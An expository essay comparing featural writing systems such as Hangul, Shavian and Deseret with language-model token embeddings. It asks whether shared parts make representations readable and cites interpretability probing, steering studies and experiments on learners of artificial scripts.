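# Featural scripts and interpretable token embeddings: can shared parts make learned representations readable?

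## What are featural scripts and token embeddings, and why compare them?

In Hangul, the Korean alphabet, the letter ㄱ stands for the consonant /k/ and ㅋ for /kʰ/, the same consonant followed by a puff of breath, which linguists call aspiration. The letters differ by one stroke, which marks the aspiration. A language model represents each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A person who reads one of those numbers, say the 412th, learns nothing about the word. Comparing the two systems raises the question of whether shared, recognisable parts could make the vectors as legible as the letters.

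A *phoneme* is a speech sound that distinguishes words, as /p/ and /b/ distinguish *pin* from *bin* in English. A *phonological feature* is a property that groups phonemes. Voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, distinguishes /b/, /d/ and /g/ from /p/, /t/ and /k/. /p/ and /b/ share a place of articulation because speakers make both with their lips. Aspiration, a puff of air after a consonant, distinguishes words in Korean but not in English. English speakers aspirate the /p/ in *pin* but not in *spin*, and rarely notice the difference. A *glyph* is the drawn shape of a written symbol.

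A *featural script* is a writing system in which parts of a letter's shape stand for phonological features of its sound. In most alphabets, a letter's shape shows little about these features. For example, nothing in the shapes of *t* and *d* shows that the tongue makes both sounds in the same place. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson introduced the term with Hangul as a main example. His *A featural system* describes Hangul letters as having an internal structure that correlates with phonetic features. John DeFrancis objected that Hangul encodes too few of the features of Korean to be called featural.

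Hangul is interesting here because its letters reuse the same parts. The stroke that turns ㄱ into ㅋ also turns ㄷ /t/ into ㅌ /tʰ/. Doubling a letter marks a tense sound, so ㄱ, ㅋ and ㄲ, all made at the back of the mouth, look related. Someone who knows the stroke rule and the sound of ㄷ can work out the sound of ㅌ without having seen it before. The rule has exceptions, but it holds often enough to be useful.

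### From tokens to vectors

A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, units that are often a word or part of a word, and gives each an ID number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, supposes that "cat" is token 5847, "dog" is 8392 and "democracy" is 3021. The numbers are arbitrary. The model uses the ID to look up one row in a table. That row is the *token embedding*, the fixed vector that the model starts from before it takes context into account. According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), many models have a vocabulary of around 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, with one row for each.

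*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) separates two things that the lookup combines. The ID selects a row, and the numbers in that row are learned rather than set by hand. Training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, to improve the model's predictions.

From there the model computes a long series of further vectors for each token, called *activations*, which depend on the token's context. The token "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "bank loan" but different activations. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sorted the token embeddings of an open model, RoBERTa-base, into clusters, inspected them by hand, and found that the embeddings already contain a range of semantic information before the model computes any activations.

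A toy example shows how such information can sit in numbers that nobody can read. Take embeddings of four numbers each:

- cat: (3, −1, 2, 0)
- dog: (2, −1, 3, 1)
- democracy: (−1, 2, 2, 3)

The usual way to compare two vectors is *cosine similarity*, which measures how nearly they point the same way. Multiply the vectors position by position, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

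cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For "cat" and "dog" the sum is 6 + 1 + 6 + 0 = 13, and the lengths are √14 and √15, so the similarity is 13/√210, or about 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. For "cat" and "democracy" the sum is −3 − 2 + 4 + 0 = −1 and the similarity is about −0.06, which indicates almost no relation. Yet the third number is 2 for both "cat" and "democracy", and 3 for "dog". A reader who interpreted that number on its own, like a stroke in a featural script, would group "cat" with "democracy". The similarity between "cat" and "dog" appears only when we compare the whole vectors.

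This is normal in a *distributed representation*, a code in which each item is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with a local representation, which uses one unit for each item and is much easier to understand. The advantage of a distributed code is generalisation. In the paper's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead from the chimpanzee pattern. Because gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, the adjustment automatically carries over to them.

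*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) summarises earlier research on word2vec, a simpler kind of word embedding, which found interpretable meaning in *directions* through the space but not in single positions in the list of numbers. A direction combines many positions in fixed proportions. Large models may also hold more such directions than they have positions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. If embeddings have anything like Hangul's strokes, directions are therefore more likely candidates than positions. Popular explanations often make embeddings sound more like Hangul than they are. *From Tokens To Agents*, for example, asks the reader to imagine that one dimension might capture gender, separating "king" from "queen", and another status. If "dimension" means a numbered position, that description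 is wrong for the models it is usually used to explain.

### Designing and probing

Two different proposals go under the idea of giving embeddings shared parts, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

The design proposal is to build representations so that related concepts share components that a person can inspect, much as the inventors of Hangul gave related consonants a common shape. Hinton and colleagues described something close to this. They argued that for a network to learn what is true of apes in general, part of the pattern should be identical for every ape, and the rest should distinguish one ape from another. Their aim was generalisation, but a person who knew which units held the ape part could also read it. In a recent and very small attempt, *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026) trained compact language models on a vocabulary of 2,000 words.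 One version had ordinary token embeddings of 256 numbers, another allowed no negative numbers, and a third added a method intended to make the features coherent. The third gave more interpretable features over five training runs. People still had to work out what its features meant after training, which is not necessary with the strokes in Hangul.

The probing proposal leaves the model unchanged and treats shared components as a hypothesis to test on vectors that training has already produced. Kozlowski and colleagues did this with the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. To find a direction for *kind–cruel*, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them. They built 28 such directions and scored 301 words on each by cosine similarity. The scores correlated with American survey respondents'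 ratings of the same words at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. That is a substantial match given how noisy such ratings are, but at the low end of the range a word's score is a poor predictor of its rating.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for distinguishing interpretability designed into a model from interpretation with outside tools. An interpretable component is part of the model's design if it lies on the path of the computation, so that changing it directly changes the output. Outside tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary, approximate the model's computation and can get it wrong. A designed code may make the model less capable, or the model may learn to use the code's parts in ways the designer did not intend. An outside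 tool does not reduce the model's ability, but it may find patterns that interest the researcher and that the model does not use.

### Systematic, readable, faithful

We can judge the result by three separate criteria, however the shared parts were produced. A code is *systematic* if similar items have similar forms, whether or not anyone notices. It is *readable* if a person can use it to correctly infer properties of an item they haven't seen before. A description is *faithful* if it names what the model uses to produce its output.

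Systematicity is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. Jee, Tamariz and Shillcock (2023), in *Quantified Grapho-Phonemic Systematicity in Korean Hangeul*, wrote each Korean phoneme as a row of zeros and ones, one for each articulatory feature, and measured the distance between every pair of phonemes. They then measured the distance between every pair of letters, both by the strokes they share and by comparing their images, and checked whether the two sets of distances rise together. Jee (2025), in *Universal preference for Korean-type grapho-phonemic systematicity*, reports a correlation of 0.6 for Hangul. The same line of research found weaker but significant correlations in ordinary scripts such as Greek and Arabic, and none in Klingon or Aurebesh, two alphabets invented for films and television.

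Being able to list an embedding's parts does not make it readable if those parts have no meaning. Bochkov replaced the learned embedding table with a fixed code: the token's ID written as 16 binary digits, repeated until it filled the 2,048 positions of the input. Before training starts, a person can write down any token's vector and name every other token that shares a given digit with it. But the digits encode only the token's identity, so sharing them doesn't indicate similar meaning. With the IDs from the guide's example, "cat" and "dog" have two 1s in common, while "cat" and "democracy" have five. The models still learned to use the code. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, four models with fixed codes scored between 42.3% and 44.5%, against 47.7% for a model with a learned table. This raises a problem for the design proposal, because if later layers can build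 most of what they need from arbitrary digits, giving the parts careful names does not guarantee that those layers will keep using them as named.

Hangul can be systematic without being readable to someone who has not been told its rule. In *Does Korean Grapho-Phonemic Systematicity Enhance Spontaneous Learning?*, Jee, Tamariz and Shillcock (2024) had 61 students in Edinburgh learn Korean letters from their shapes and sounds, without instruction. Each student learned either the consonants or the vowels with their true sounds, and the other set with the sounds shuffled. If the students had picked up the system, the true pairings should have been easier, but the difference was not significant for consonants or for vowels. The sample was small enough to miss a modest benefit, and the task was to remember pairs, which is easier than inferring the sound of a new letter. Still, a 0.6 correlation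 between shape and sound did not noticeably help people who had no reason to expect it, which suggests that readability depends on whether the reader knows the rule as well as on the code.

The third test matters because a code can be readable and still mislead about the model. Suppose someone finds a direction along which the names of animals score high. They use it to predict that a token they have never examined names an animal, and they are right. Then they delete the direction from every embedding, and the model's output doesn't change. The direction was readable and gave correct information about the token, but the model was not using it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) similarly distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Its worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant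 will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at the prediction.

The most direct way to check whether a model uses directions that people can name is to change them and see how its answers change. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a component that seemed to stand for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Kozlowski and colleagues ran a similar check on embeddings, shifting a word such as "winter" towards *beautiful* and asking the model about its associations. The answers also shifted on neighbouring scales, so that a more beautiful winter became a kinder one too. Directions that people can name evidently affect these models' answers, but unlike the strokes of a featural script, they do not act independently.

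This step is easy to skip when an explanation is fluent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a method from Anthropic in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly saying what it does, just as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. The reward indeed doesn't require a correct explanation, but Anthropic also supported its case studies with other evidence. In one test, its researchers edited a description so that a planned rhyme read "mouse" instead of "rabbit", then steered the model using the difference between the activations produced from the two descriptions. The model ended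 its line on "mouse" about half the time. Such checks have to be made case by case, and there is no agreed way to score the results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

### An analogy without a research programme

The comparison between featural scripts and token embeddings is an analogy to be tested rather than an established research programme, and most work that brings Hangul and neural networks together has other aims. *SCRIPT* (2026) feeds the internal structure of Hangul into Korean language models so that they handle small differences in word form better. It does not aim to make the vectors readable to people. *Geometric Patterns of Meaning* (2026) does link featural scripts and embeddings directly. It plots the embeddings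 of characters from several scripts, observes that the Korean ones fall along a line, and attributes the line to the alphabet's featural design. But the line could have many causes, such as the order in which computers number Korean characters, and the plot alone cannot distinguish between them.

The nearest precedent is *Hangul Fonts Dataset* (Livezey, Hwang and Bouchard, 2019), which contains images of all 11,172 possible Korean syllable blocks in 35 fonts. The rules for composing a block are known exactly, so researchers can use the images to test which parts a network has learned to represent. Livezey and colleagues trained networks to name the first consonant, the vowel or the final consonant of a block. A simple classifier could recover those labels from the networks' activations, but it could not recover the basic shapes that make up the letters better than chance in any network or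 at any layer. These were plain networks trained on images, so the result is not evidence about words. It does show that a network can learn from symbols made of shared parts without keeping the parts in a form that is easy to find.

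## How do Hangul and other featural scripts show sounds in the shapes of letters?

The basic shapes that Livezey and colleagues looked for in their networks come from a script of 28 letters that King Sejong of Korea announced around the start of 1444. He wanted people who could not master Chinese characters to be able to write their own language. In 1446, scholars at his court published a commentary, the *Hunminjeongeum Haerye*, that explained where the shapes of the letters came from.

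### Building the consonants

The commentary starts from five consonants. Each letter is a rough picture of the part of the mouth that produces the sound:

- ㄱ /k/: the root of the tongue blocking the palate
- ㄴ /n/: the tongue touching the upper palate
- ㅁ /m/: the mouth
- ㅅ /s/: an incisor
- ㅇ, silent at the start of a syllable: the throat

It takes some goodwill to see a tooth in ㅅ. But each shape fixes a place of articulation, and letters for other sounds from the same place can reuse it. They do so by adding strokes, which according to the commentary mark a more "severe" sound:

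- ㄱ /k/ → ㅋ /kʰ/
- ㄴ /n/ → ㄷ /t/ → ㅌ /tʰ/
- ㅁ /m/ → ㅂ /p/ → ㅍ /pʰ/
- ㅅ /s/ → ㅈ, close to the *ch* of *chin* → ㅊ, the same with a stronger puff of air
- ㅇ → ㆆ, the catch in the middle of *uh-oh* → ㅎ /h/

That makes fourteen letters. Three exceptions, ㄹ, ㆁ and ㅿ, bring the original consonants to seventeen.

Doubling a letter gives ㄲ, ㄸ, ㅃ, ㅆ and ㅉ. The inventors meant these only for transcribing Chinese, but modern Korean uses them for its tense consonants, which speakers produce with a tightened throat and almost no puff of air. Many Korean consonants come in plain, aspirated and tense versions, as Jee and colleagues describe. These differences can change a word's meaning, as in 달 ("moon"), 탈 ("mask") and 딸 ("daughter").

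Six of the letters, set against their features, show how the scheme works and where it slips:

| Letter | Sound | Place of articulation | Type of consonant | Graphic parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ㄱ | /k/ | back of the tongue | plain | ㄱ |
| ㅋ | /kʰ/ | back of the tongue | aspirated | ㄱ + one stroke |
| ㄲ | /k͈/ | back of the tongue | tense | ㄱ twice |
| ㄷ | /t/ | front of the tongue | plain | ㄴ + one stroke |
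| ㅌ | /tʰ/ | front of the tongue | aspirated | ㄴ + two strokes |
| ㄸ | /t͈/ | front of the tongue | tense | ㄷ twice |

Place of articulation is easy to read off the last column, because everything with ㄱ in it is made with the back of the tongue and everything with ㄴ in it with the front. The strokes are harder to read. One added stroke means "aspirated" in ㅋ but "plain" in ㄷ, because the two series start from different kinds of sound. ㄱ is already a stop, a consonant that blocks the air completely. ㄴ is a nasal, which lets air out through the nose, so its first stroke turns it into a stop and its second adds aspiration. In the series from ㅅ, the first stroke turns a hiss into a stop that ends in a hiss. A stroke therefore marks a step up a scale rather than any one feature, and a reader has to know where each scale begins.

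The commentary itself lists three letters as exceptions. ㆁ stands for the nasal /ŋ/, the last sound of *sing*. A more regular design would have started the ㄱ series from this sound, but the inventors based its letter on the throat shape ㅇ. At the time, /ŋ/ was disappearing from the start of Chinese syllables, so they saw a link between it and the absence of a consonant. ㄹ, for a sound between /l/ and /r/, adds strokes to ㄴ. It is also a tongue sound, but it isn't a more severe /n/ in the sense that ㄷ is. In ㅿ, which once stood for /z/, the stroke added to ㅅ corresponds to voicing.

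### Building the vowels

The vowel letters are built from three elements: a flat line ㅡ for the earth, an upright line ㅣ for a person and a dot ㆍ for heaven. Each was also a vowel by itself. A dot above the flat line gives ㅗ /o/, and a dot below it gives ㅜ /u/. A dot to the right of the upright line gives ㅏ /a/, and a dot to the left gives ㅓ /ʌ/. In modern type the dot has become a short stroke. A second dot adds a *y* sound before the vowel, so ㅏ /a/ becomes ㅑ /ja/ and ㅗ /o/ becomes ㅛ /jo/. The three elements, the four vowels with one dot and the four with two make up the original eleven vowels.

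The position of the dot also shows a vowel's class. The commentary calls vowels with the dot above or to the right *yang*, and those with it below or to the left *yin*. Fifteenth-century Korean had vowel harmony, a rule against mixing the two classes within a word, though ㅣ could go with either. The dot therefore showed which vowels could occur together, a pattern in the sound system that can't be seen in the movements of a speaker's mouth.

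However, the dot does not keep its own sound inside these letters, which the linguist Young-Key Kim-Renaud identified as a weakness. ㆍ was a vowel, but ㅑ, with its two dots, does not contain that vowel twice. Later changes in pronunciation have further weakened the link between shape and sound. For example, ㅚ combines ㅗ /o/ and ㅣ /i/, so by the general rule it should sound like /oi/, but its standard value is now /ø/, a single vowel like the one in French *peu*.

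### What the designers had before they drew

A featural script needs a short, stable list of sounds. A language has a few dozen phonemes, and its speakers almost never add a new consonant, though they add new words all the time. Hangul's designers also had an existing analysis of consonants to start from. Chinese scholars had long sorted the consonants that begin syllables into classes, 36 in the version that Sejong's court probably knew best, and had arranged them in a grid. The rows gave the part of the mouth where a consonant is made, and the columns gave the kind of sound, with "wholly clear" for plain consonants, "partly clear" for aspirated ones and "neither clear nor muddy" for nasals and similar sounds.

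Hangul's consonants fill that grid. ㄱ, ㅋ and ㄲ are in neighbouring cells in the row for the back of the tongue, and ㄷ, ㅌ and ㄸ are in the same columns one row down. According to the historian Gari Ledyard, ㅅ had a voiced partner, ㅿ, but ㄱ, ㄷ and ㅂ had none because the Chinese classes left no place for them. The Chinese system treated everything after the first consonant as one unit, so the Koreans had to analyse the vowels themselves.

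It is uncertain how far the designers followed explicit rules. Ledyard disputes parts of the commentary's account. The linguist Sang-Oak Lee argued in 1997 that the letters may have developed by trial and error, and that the stroke rule served partly to justify them afterwards. His argument applies more to the strokes than to the grid, which was centuries older than the letters. Whoever drew ㅋ already knew that /k/ and /kʰ/ were related and how they differed.

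### Other scripts with featural parts

Many writing systems have some featural element. Japanese has a single such mark in an otherwise arbitrary script, a pair of small ticks that adds voicing. The ticks turn か *ka* into が *ga* and た *ta* into だ *da*. The shapes of か and た themselves don't show how their sounds are related.

*Systematicity in language and the fast and slow creation of writing systems* (Jee, Tamariz and Shillcock, 2022) describes two alphabets invented for English that go further. Isaac Pitman's nineteenth-century shorthand distinguishes voiced from voiceless consonants by the thickness of the line, so /b/ is a heavier /p/. The Shavian alphabet, which came out of a bequest by the playwright George Bernard Shaw, makes the same distinction by rotating the letter. Both are more consistent than Hangul's stroke, because thickness or rotation always means voicing when it distinguishes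 a voiced consonant from its voiceless counterpart.

Alexander Melville Bell published Visible Speech in 1867, and teachers used it to help deaf people learn to speak. It applies the principle almost throughout. Its consonants are C-shaped curves. The direction the curve opens shows which part of the mouth makes the sound, and further marks show voicing and whether the air is blocked. The *Hangulphabet*, a phonetic notation from 2012, is similar. One part of each consonant symbol shows the place of articulation, another shows the manner, and a line through the symbol shows voicing. Both systems are meant for speech sounds in general rather than for one language, so they need many more combinations than Hangul does.

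Deseret is a doubtful example of a featural script. Latter-day Saints in Utah developed it for English between 1847 and 1854, and lists of featural scripts sometimes include it on the grounds that its vowels, and its pairs of voiced and voiceless consonants, look alike. According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, its leader Brigham Young wanted to make English simpler and more consistent for children and immigrants learning it, and the alphabet has one character for each of 38 sounds in an earlier phonetic alphabet by Pitman. Young's goal required one letter for each sound, but it didn't require related sounds to have related letters.

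The reference shapes for Deseret in Unicode, the standard that lets computers display the script, give only weak support to the claim that it is featural. 𐐝 /s/ and 𐐞 /z/ do look related, rather like an 8 and a 6. But 𐐛, the *th* of *thin*, looks like an L, while its voiced partner 𐐜, the *th* of *then*, looks like a Y. 𐐟, the *sh* of *ship*, looks like a D, and its voiced partner 𐐠, the middle consonant of *measure*, looks like an S. The shapes change differently in each pair, so someone who has learned one pair cannot predict the next. The Unicode Consortium describes its reference shapes as "not prescriptive", and fonts do vary, but ordinary variation between fonts would not add a common mark for voicing. Similar-looking vowels would support the claim only if they shared a part with a constant meaning. Some Deseret letters resemble each other, but it is hard to call the script featural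 in the sense that Hangul or Pitman's shorthand is.

Readers did complain that Deseret's letters looked too much alike, though for a different reason. Its designers left out ascenders and descenders, the parts of letters such as *b* and *p* that rise above the others or hang below the line, because these narrow parts wear down quickly on metal type. An 1875 article in the *Juvenile Instructor* called the letters "trying to the eye, because of their uniformity". The letters' equal height did not represent a shared feature of their sounds, so the complaint applies to monotonous shapes in general rather than to featural design.

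The Deseret alphabet failed partly because of its letter shapes, but cost and easy access to other English books also contributed. George Watt, who probably did the most to shape the letters, complained as early as 1854 that they slowed writing. The church spent about $20,000 on the alphabet, and Orson Pratt, who transcribed its books, estimated in 1859 that textbooks for all the territory's schoolchildren would cost more than $5 million. Official publishing stopped after four books, according to the website From the Desk. The printers made only 500 copies of the complete Book of Mormon, and the new transcontinental railway made other English books easy to get in Utah.

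### Is Hangul really featural?

John DeFrancis objected to Sampson's label, arguing that Hangul encodes too few features and that most people who can read it never actively learn or use the principles behind the letter shapes. Chin-Woo Kim replied in 1997 that DeFrancis had overcounted Korean's features, which made Hangul's coverage look worse than it is, and that the structure exists whether or not readers perceive it. Kim is right to separate the structure from readers' awareness of it, because that awareness is relevant to whether Hangul is readable, not to whether it is systematic.

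Scholars still disagree about how much structure a script needs to count as featural. Richard Sproat called Hangul "an intelligently constructed segmental alphabet" in 2000. On this view, each letter stands for a whole phoneme, as in other alphabets, and the resemblances between related letters are a clever extra. The table above gives him some support, because an added stroke has no fixed meaning on its own. Lee (2009) disagreed and called Hangul "the optimal featural system". He compared it with Bell's Visible Speech, which DeFrancis had accepted as truly featural. Bell kept so strictly to his C-shaped curves that many of the letters are easy to confuse, and in Lee's view this consistency made the script impractical. Lee argued that Hangul was deliberately kept just short of fully featural for practical reasons.

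There is little evidence that the choice of shapes was deliberate, since no surviving record explains why the designers rejected one shape and chose another. But the comparison shows that a more featural script is not necessarily better, and Sampson's critics could accept that without accepting his featural label. Pae, Winskel and Kim (2025) consider the label debatable and hard to falsify.

### Measuring the match between shape and sound

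Measuring how closely letter shapes match sounds avoids having to decide which scripts count as featural. Jee reports a correlation of 0.6 for Hangul when the letters are compared by their strokes, a method that follows the script's design principles. Comparing the letters simply as pictures gives a weaker correlation.

The picture measure is the *Hausdorff distance*. A computer measures the gap from each black pixel of one letter to the nearest black pixel of the other, then does the same in the other direction. The largest gap is the distance between the letters. Jee and colleagues (2022) averaged this distance over many Korean fonts and found a correlation with sound of only 0.24. In single fonts the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.39. It was 0.18 for Pitman's shorthand and 0.19 for Shavian.

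The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so the drop from 0.6 to 0.24 is a drop from 36% to about 6%. The letters are the same in both cases, but the higher figure comes from a measure that already includes the designers' idea of which parts count, while the lower one comes from a measure that treats each letter as a patch of ink. At least for an algorithm, Hangul's structure is much easier to detect when the relevant parts are specified in advance.

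A correlation can also arise without any shared parts. For Arabic, Hebrew and English, the measure that matched sound best was the cruder *pixel count*, the amount of ink in each letter. English capitals in the font Constantia reached a correlation of 0.29 on this measure, higher than Hangul's average on the Hausdorff distance. Jee and colleagues explain the correlation by effort, since sounds that take more work to pronounce tend to have letters that take more work to write. Even if they are right, no part of a capital B means "voiced". The correlations show that similar sounds have similar letters, but we need an analysis like the one in the table to show that the similarity comes from reusable parts.

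### Shared parts against distinct letters

Letters that share more parts are harder to tell apart. A single stroke separates 달 "moon" from 탈 "mask", and a reader can miss it if the text is smudged or read in a hurry. To check their picture measure, Jee and colleagues compared it with older records of the mistakes people made identifying degraded English letters. People more often confused pairs with closer shapes. The correlations were modest, at −0.29 and −0.14 for the two halves of the data, but featural scripts have such close pairs by design, and have them for the sounds that are most alike.

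The designer of a script can make letters that share parts harder to confuse by adding extra parts. Three parts, each either present or absent, can make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 letters. If the script uses all eight, a reader who misses one part always sees another valid letter. With six parts, the designer can choose eight combinations so that any two differ in at least three places. A reader who misses one part can then still identify the letter, because what they saw differs from the correct letter in one place and from every other letter in at least two. Three of the six parts can still stand for features of the sound, while the other three only guard against misreading. Letters can therefore share parts and remain distinct, but people have to learn and write more strokes.

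Existing scripts seem to have that drawback. Kim, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues compared the letters of 43 writing systems with 516 phoneme inventories from a database of the world's languages in *Letter shapes phonology* (2024). The full study appeared as *The phonology of letter shapes* (2025). Linguists have an agreed set of features for sounds but none for letter shapes, so the researchers collected shape features from the public through an online game. In it, 1,683 people repeatedly sorted a script's letters into two groups by any visual difference they liked, producing 19,591 classifications. An algorithm then picked the smallest set of classifications that could tell each script's letters apart.

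The study used two metrics. *Feature economy* measures how many features a system needs for the number of symbols it has. Eight symbols need at least three yes-or-no features and at most seven, the number needed when each feature singles out only one symbol. *Feature informativeness* measures how often two symbols differ on a given feature. They differ most often when the feature splits the set in half. Hangul's fourteen basic modern consonants, for example, form 91 pairs. A mark on seven of the letters would separate 49 of those pairs, while a mark on one letter would separate only 13. Aspiration, which applies to ㅋ, ㅌ, ㅍ and ㅊ, separates 40.

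Letters scored lower than phonemes on both measures. Scripts use more features to distinguish a similar number of items, and each feature is less informative. The comparison may favour speech, because linguists have spent decades refining economical features for sounds, while the features for letters were whatever players noticed. *Letter shapes do not encode information as efficiently as the sounds of languages do* (Morin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two checks that partly address this. First, the number of features on which two letters differed correlated at 0.75 with how different the letters looked to 180 people, so the players' features do capture something about how letters look. Second, when the researchers replaced those features with nine general criteria applied to every script, the features were still less informative than those of speech. But the nine criteria could not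 fully describe any script, so the second check is weaker evidence about economy.

Morin and colleagues attribute the difference to the hand's greater freedom. The tongue, lips and vocal cords can do only a few things independently, so languages build their sounds by recombining those few. A pen can draw almost anything, so a script that needs another distinct letter can use a new shape. The study covers all kinds of visual features, whether or not they represent anything about sound, so it does not show that featural scripts are harder to read. It does suggest that scripts don't come to reuse a small set of parts unless someone designs them that way. Hangul's consonants share strokes because the sounds they represent share movements of the mouth.

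Hangul does not always form an aspirated consonant by adding a stroke to the plain one. The obvious way to write /pʰ/ would have been to add a line across the inside of ㅂ /p/, but the result would have looked like 日. In his 1997 analysis, Lee suggested that the designers avoided this shape because readers could easily have confused it with ㅌ or ㄹ. They used ㅍ instead. Its two long parallel lines joined by two short ones still resemble ㅁ with its corners pulled apart, but it cannot be made by adding a stroke to ㅂ.

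## Do people notice and use the features that letter shapes encode?

John DeFrancis argued that most people who read Hangul never learn or use the principles behind its letter shapes. This is hard to test with Korean adults, who already know every letter by heart, and easier with people learning an unfamiliar script. An experimenter can teach them some of the letters without mentioning the parts, then check whether they can read a letter they haven't seen.

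The psychologist Brian Byrne published experiments of this kind in 1984. *Learning artificial orthographies* (Byrne and Carroll, 1989) describes his results and adds three new experiments.

### The transfer test

Each symbol in the invented script has an upper and a lower part. The upper part shows where and how the mouth makes the sound. The lower part shows voicing, with a mark like < for voiced sounds and a mark like n for voiceless ones. English has eight pairs of consonants that differ only in voicing. Learners memorise the symbols for four of the pairs, and the experimenter keeps the other four for the test:

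| | Voiced (< below) | Voiceless (n below) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols to learn | /d/, /ð/ as in *then*, /b/, /z/ | /t/, /θ/ as in *thin*, /p/, /s/ |
| Symbols in the transfer test | /g/, /v/, /ʒ/ as in *measure*, /dʒ/ as in *jam* | /k/, /f/, /ʃ/ as in *ship*, /tʃ/ as in *chin* |

During training, the experimenter shows each symbol, says its sound and corrects mistakes until the learner gets through the set without error three times in a row. In the *transfer test* that follows, the experimenter shows the symbol for /g/, for example, and the learner chooses between /g/ and /k/. The upper part of the symbol is new and would not help anyway, because /g/ and /k/ share it. The lower part is the < that the learner has already seen in the symbols for /d/, /ð/, /b/ and /z/. A learner who has worked out what those sounds have in common can answer correctly, even without knowing the word "voicing",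 while one who has memorised each symbol as a whole has to guess. Guessing gives an average score of four out of eight.

The adults in Byrne's 1984 experiments learned the symbols but mostly failed the transfer test. When Byrne first taught them the basics of how the mouth produces different consonants, they succeeded, and worked out the system from as few as four symbols.

### Looking for hidden learning

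People can fail a test and still have learned something, so Byrne and Carroll checked whether participants had picked up anything about the rule that the transfer test might have missed.

In their first experiment, 24 students learned two sets of four symbols. For half of the students, the researchers secretly swapped the voicing marks between the sets, so that < now meant voiceless. These students did not find the second set harder, as they should have if they had begun to connect < with voicing. They averaged 4.75 errors on the first set and 4.17 on the second. The students whose marks stayed the same averaged 3.42 and then 4.42, so consistency did not help them either. They also took the transfer test, and their average of 4.58 was not significantly better than guessing. However, most students needed only six to eight passes through four cards to learn a set, so they had little time to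 form a habit that the swap could disrupt.

The second experiment tested whether a hint would help. Byrne and Carroll told one group of students only that they were taking part in a memory experiment, and told another that "parts of the symbols stand for aspects of the sounds" and that working out the system would make the symbols easier to learn. Each group had 11 students, after the researchers excluded two who could not learn the symbols in the time allowed. The students with the hint made about as many errors in training as the others (27.8 against 30.5) and averaged 4.64 correct answers on the transfer test, against 4.27 for those without it.

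One student with the hint got seven out of eight. The chance of guessing at least seven correctly is 9/256, or about 3.5%, so one such score among 22 people is roughly what luck would produce. The student had noticed that the symbols came in pairs but could not explain how the two in each pair differed. Most of the others had no idea what the system was. A few felt that the sounds with the n mark were "softer", but nobody described voicing, even in everyday words.

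Byrne and Carroll expected the hint to slow people down because, in earlier research on artificial grammars, people who searched for a complicated rule followed false leads and learned less. The researchers suggest that their students avoided this problem because they could not form any hypothesis, even a wrong one. Knowing that similar sounds have similar symbols is little help to someone who cannot say how the sounds are similar.

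The third experiment gave people much more practice. Sixteen students and staff each spent four hours over four days naming symbols as fast as they could. A computer showed one symbol at a time, 2,400 times in all, with a chart of the eight symbols and their English letters always in view. Half used the systematic script, and the other half used the same symbols with sounds assigned arbitrarily. Both groups became faster, but the systematic script gave no advantage at any stage.

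Byrne and Carroll modelled this on a 1977 experiment by L. R. Brooks, who had people read a list of six words in invented letters 400 times. Over roughly the last 200 readings, people whose spellings followed the sounds of the words became faster than those whose spellings were arbitrary. Brooks had taught his participants the sound of each letter beforehand. Byrne and Carroll left that step out to find out whether people would discover the system through practice alone.

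Naming speed is an insensitive measure of whether people notice a symbol's features. After a few hundred repetitions, a person knows eight symbols by sight and may have no reason to use their parts. So someone who understood the voicing mark might still have named the symbols no faster.

### How much the null results show

The three experiments are good evidence that people did not master the system, but they don't rule out that people learned a little about it. All three found no effect, but with only 8 to 12 people per group, they could easily have missed a small one. In the transfer test, Byrne and Carroll analyzed each group separately and found that none did significantly better than guessing, but all three averages were slightly above four out of eight, the score expected from guessing. Together, the 34 people averaged 4.5, a result that luck would produce only about one time in fifty.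 Combining groups after the fact is weak evidence, but a few people may have picked up part of the rule. Even so, 4.5 out of 8 is 56% correct, far too low for anyone to rely on when reading an unfamiliar letter.

These experiments also test only one property, voicing, which is unusually hard to bring to mind. English speakers use it all the time, ending *cats* with /s/ and *dogs* with /z/ without thinking about it, but few could say what the difference is. A code that fails with voicing might still work with a property that people are more aware of.

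In 1984, Byrne used symbols whose parts stood for the *onset* and *rime* of a syllable. In *cat*, the onset is /k/ and the rime is *-at*. People can say and hear these as separate pieces, and Byrne's participants worked out the system from four symbols without any lesson in phonetics. They could evidently take a symbol apart and reuse its pieces, so the difficulty with the voicing script seems to have been recognising what the pieces stood for.

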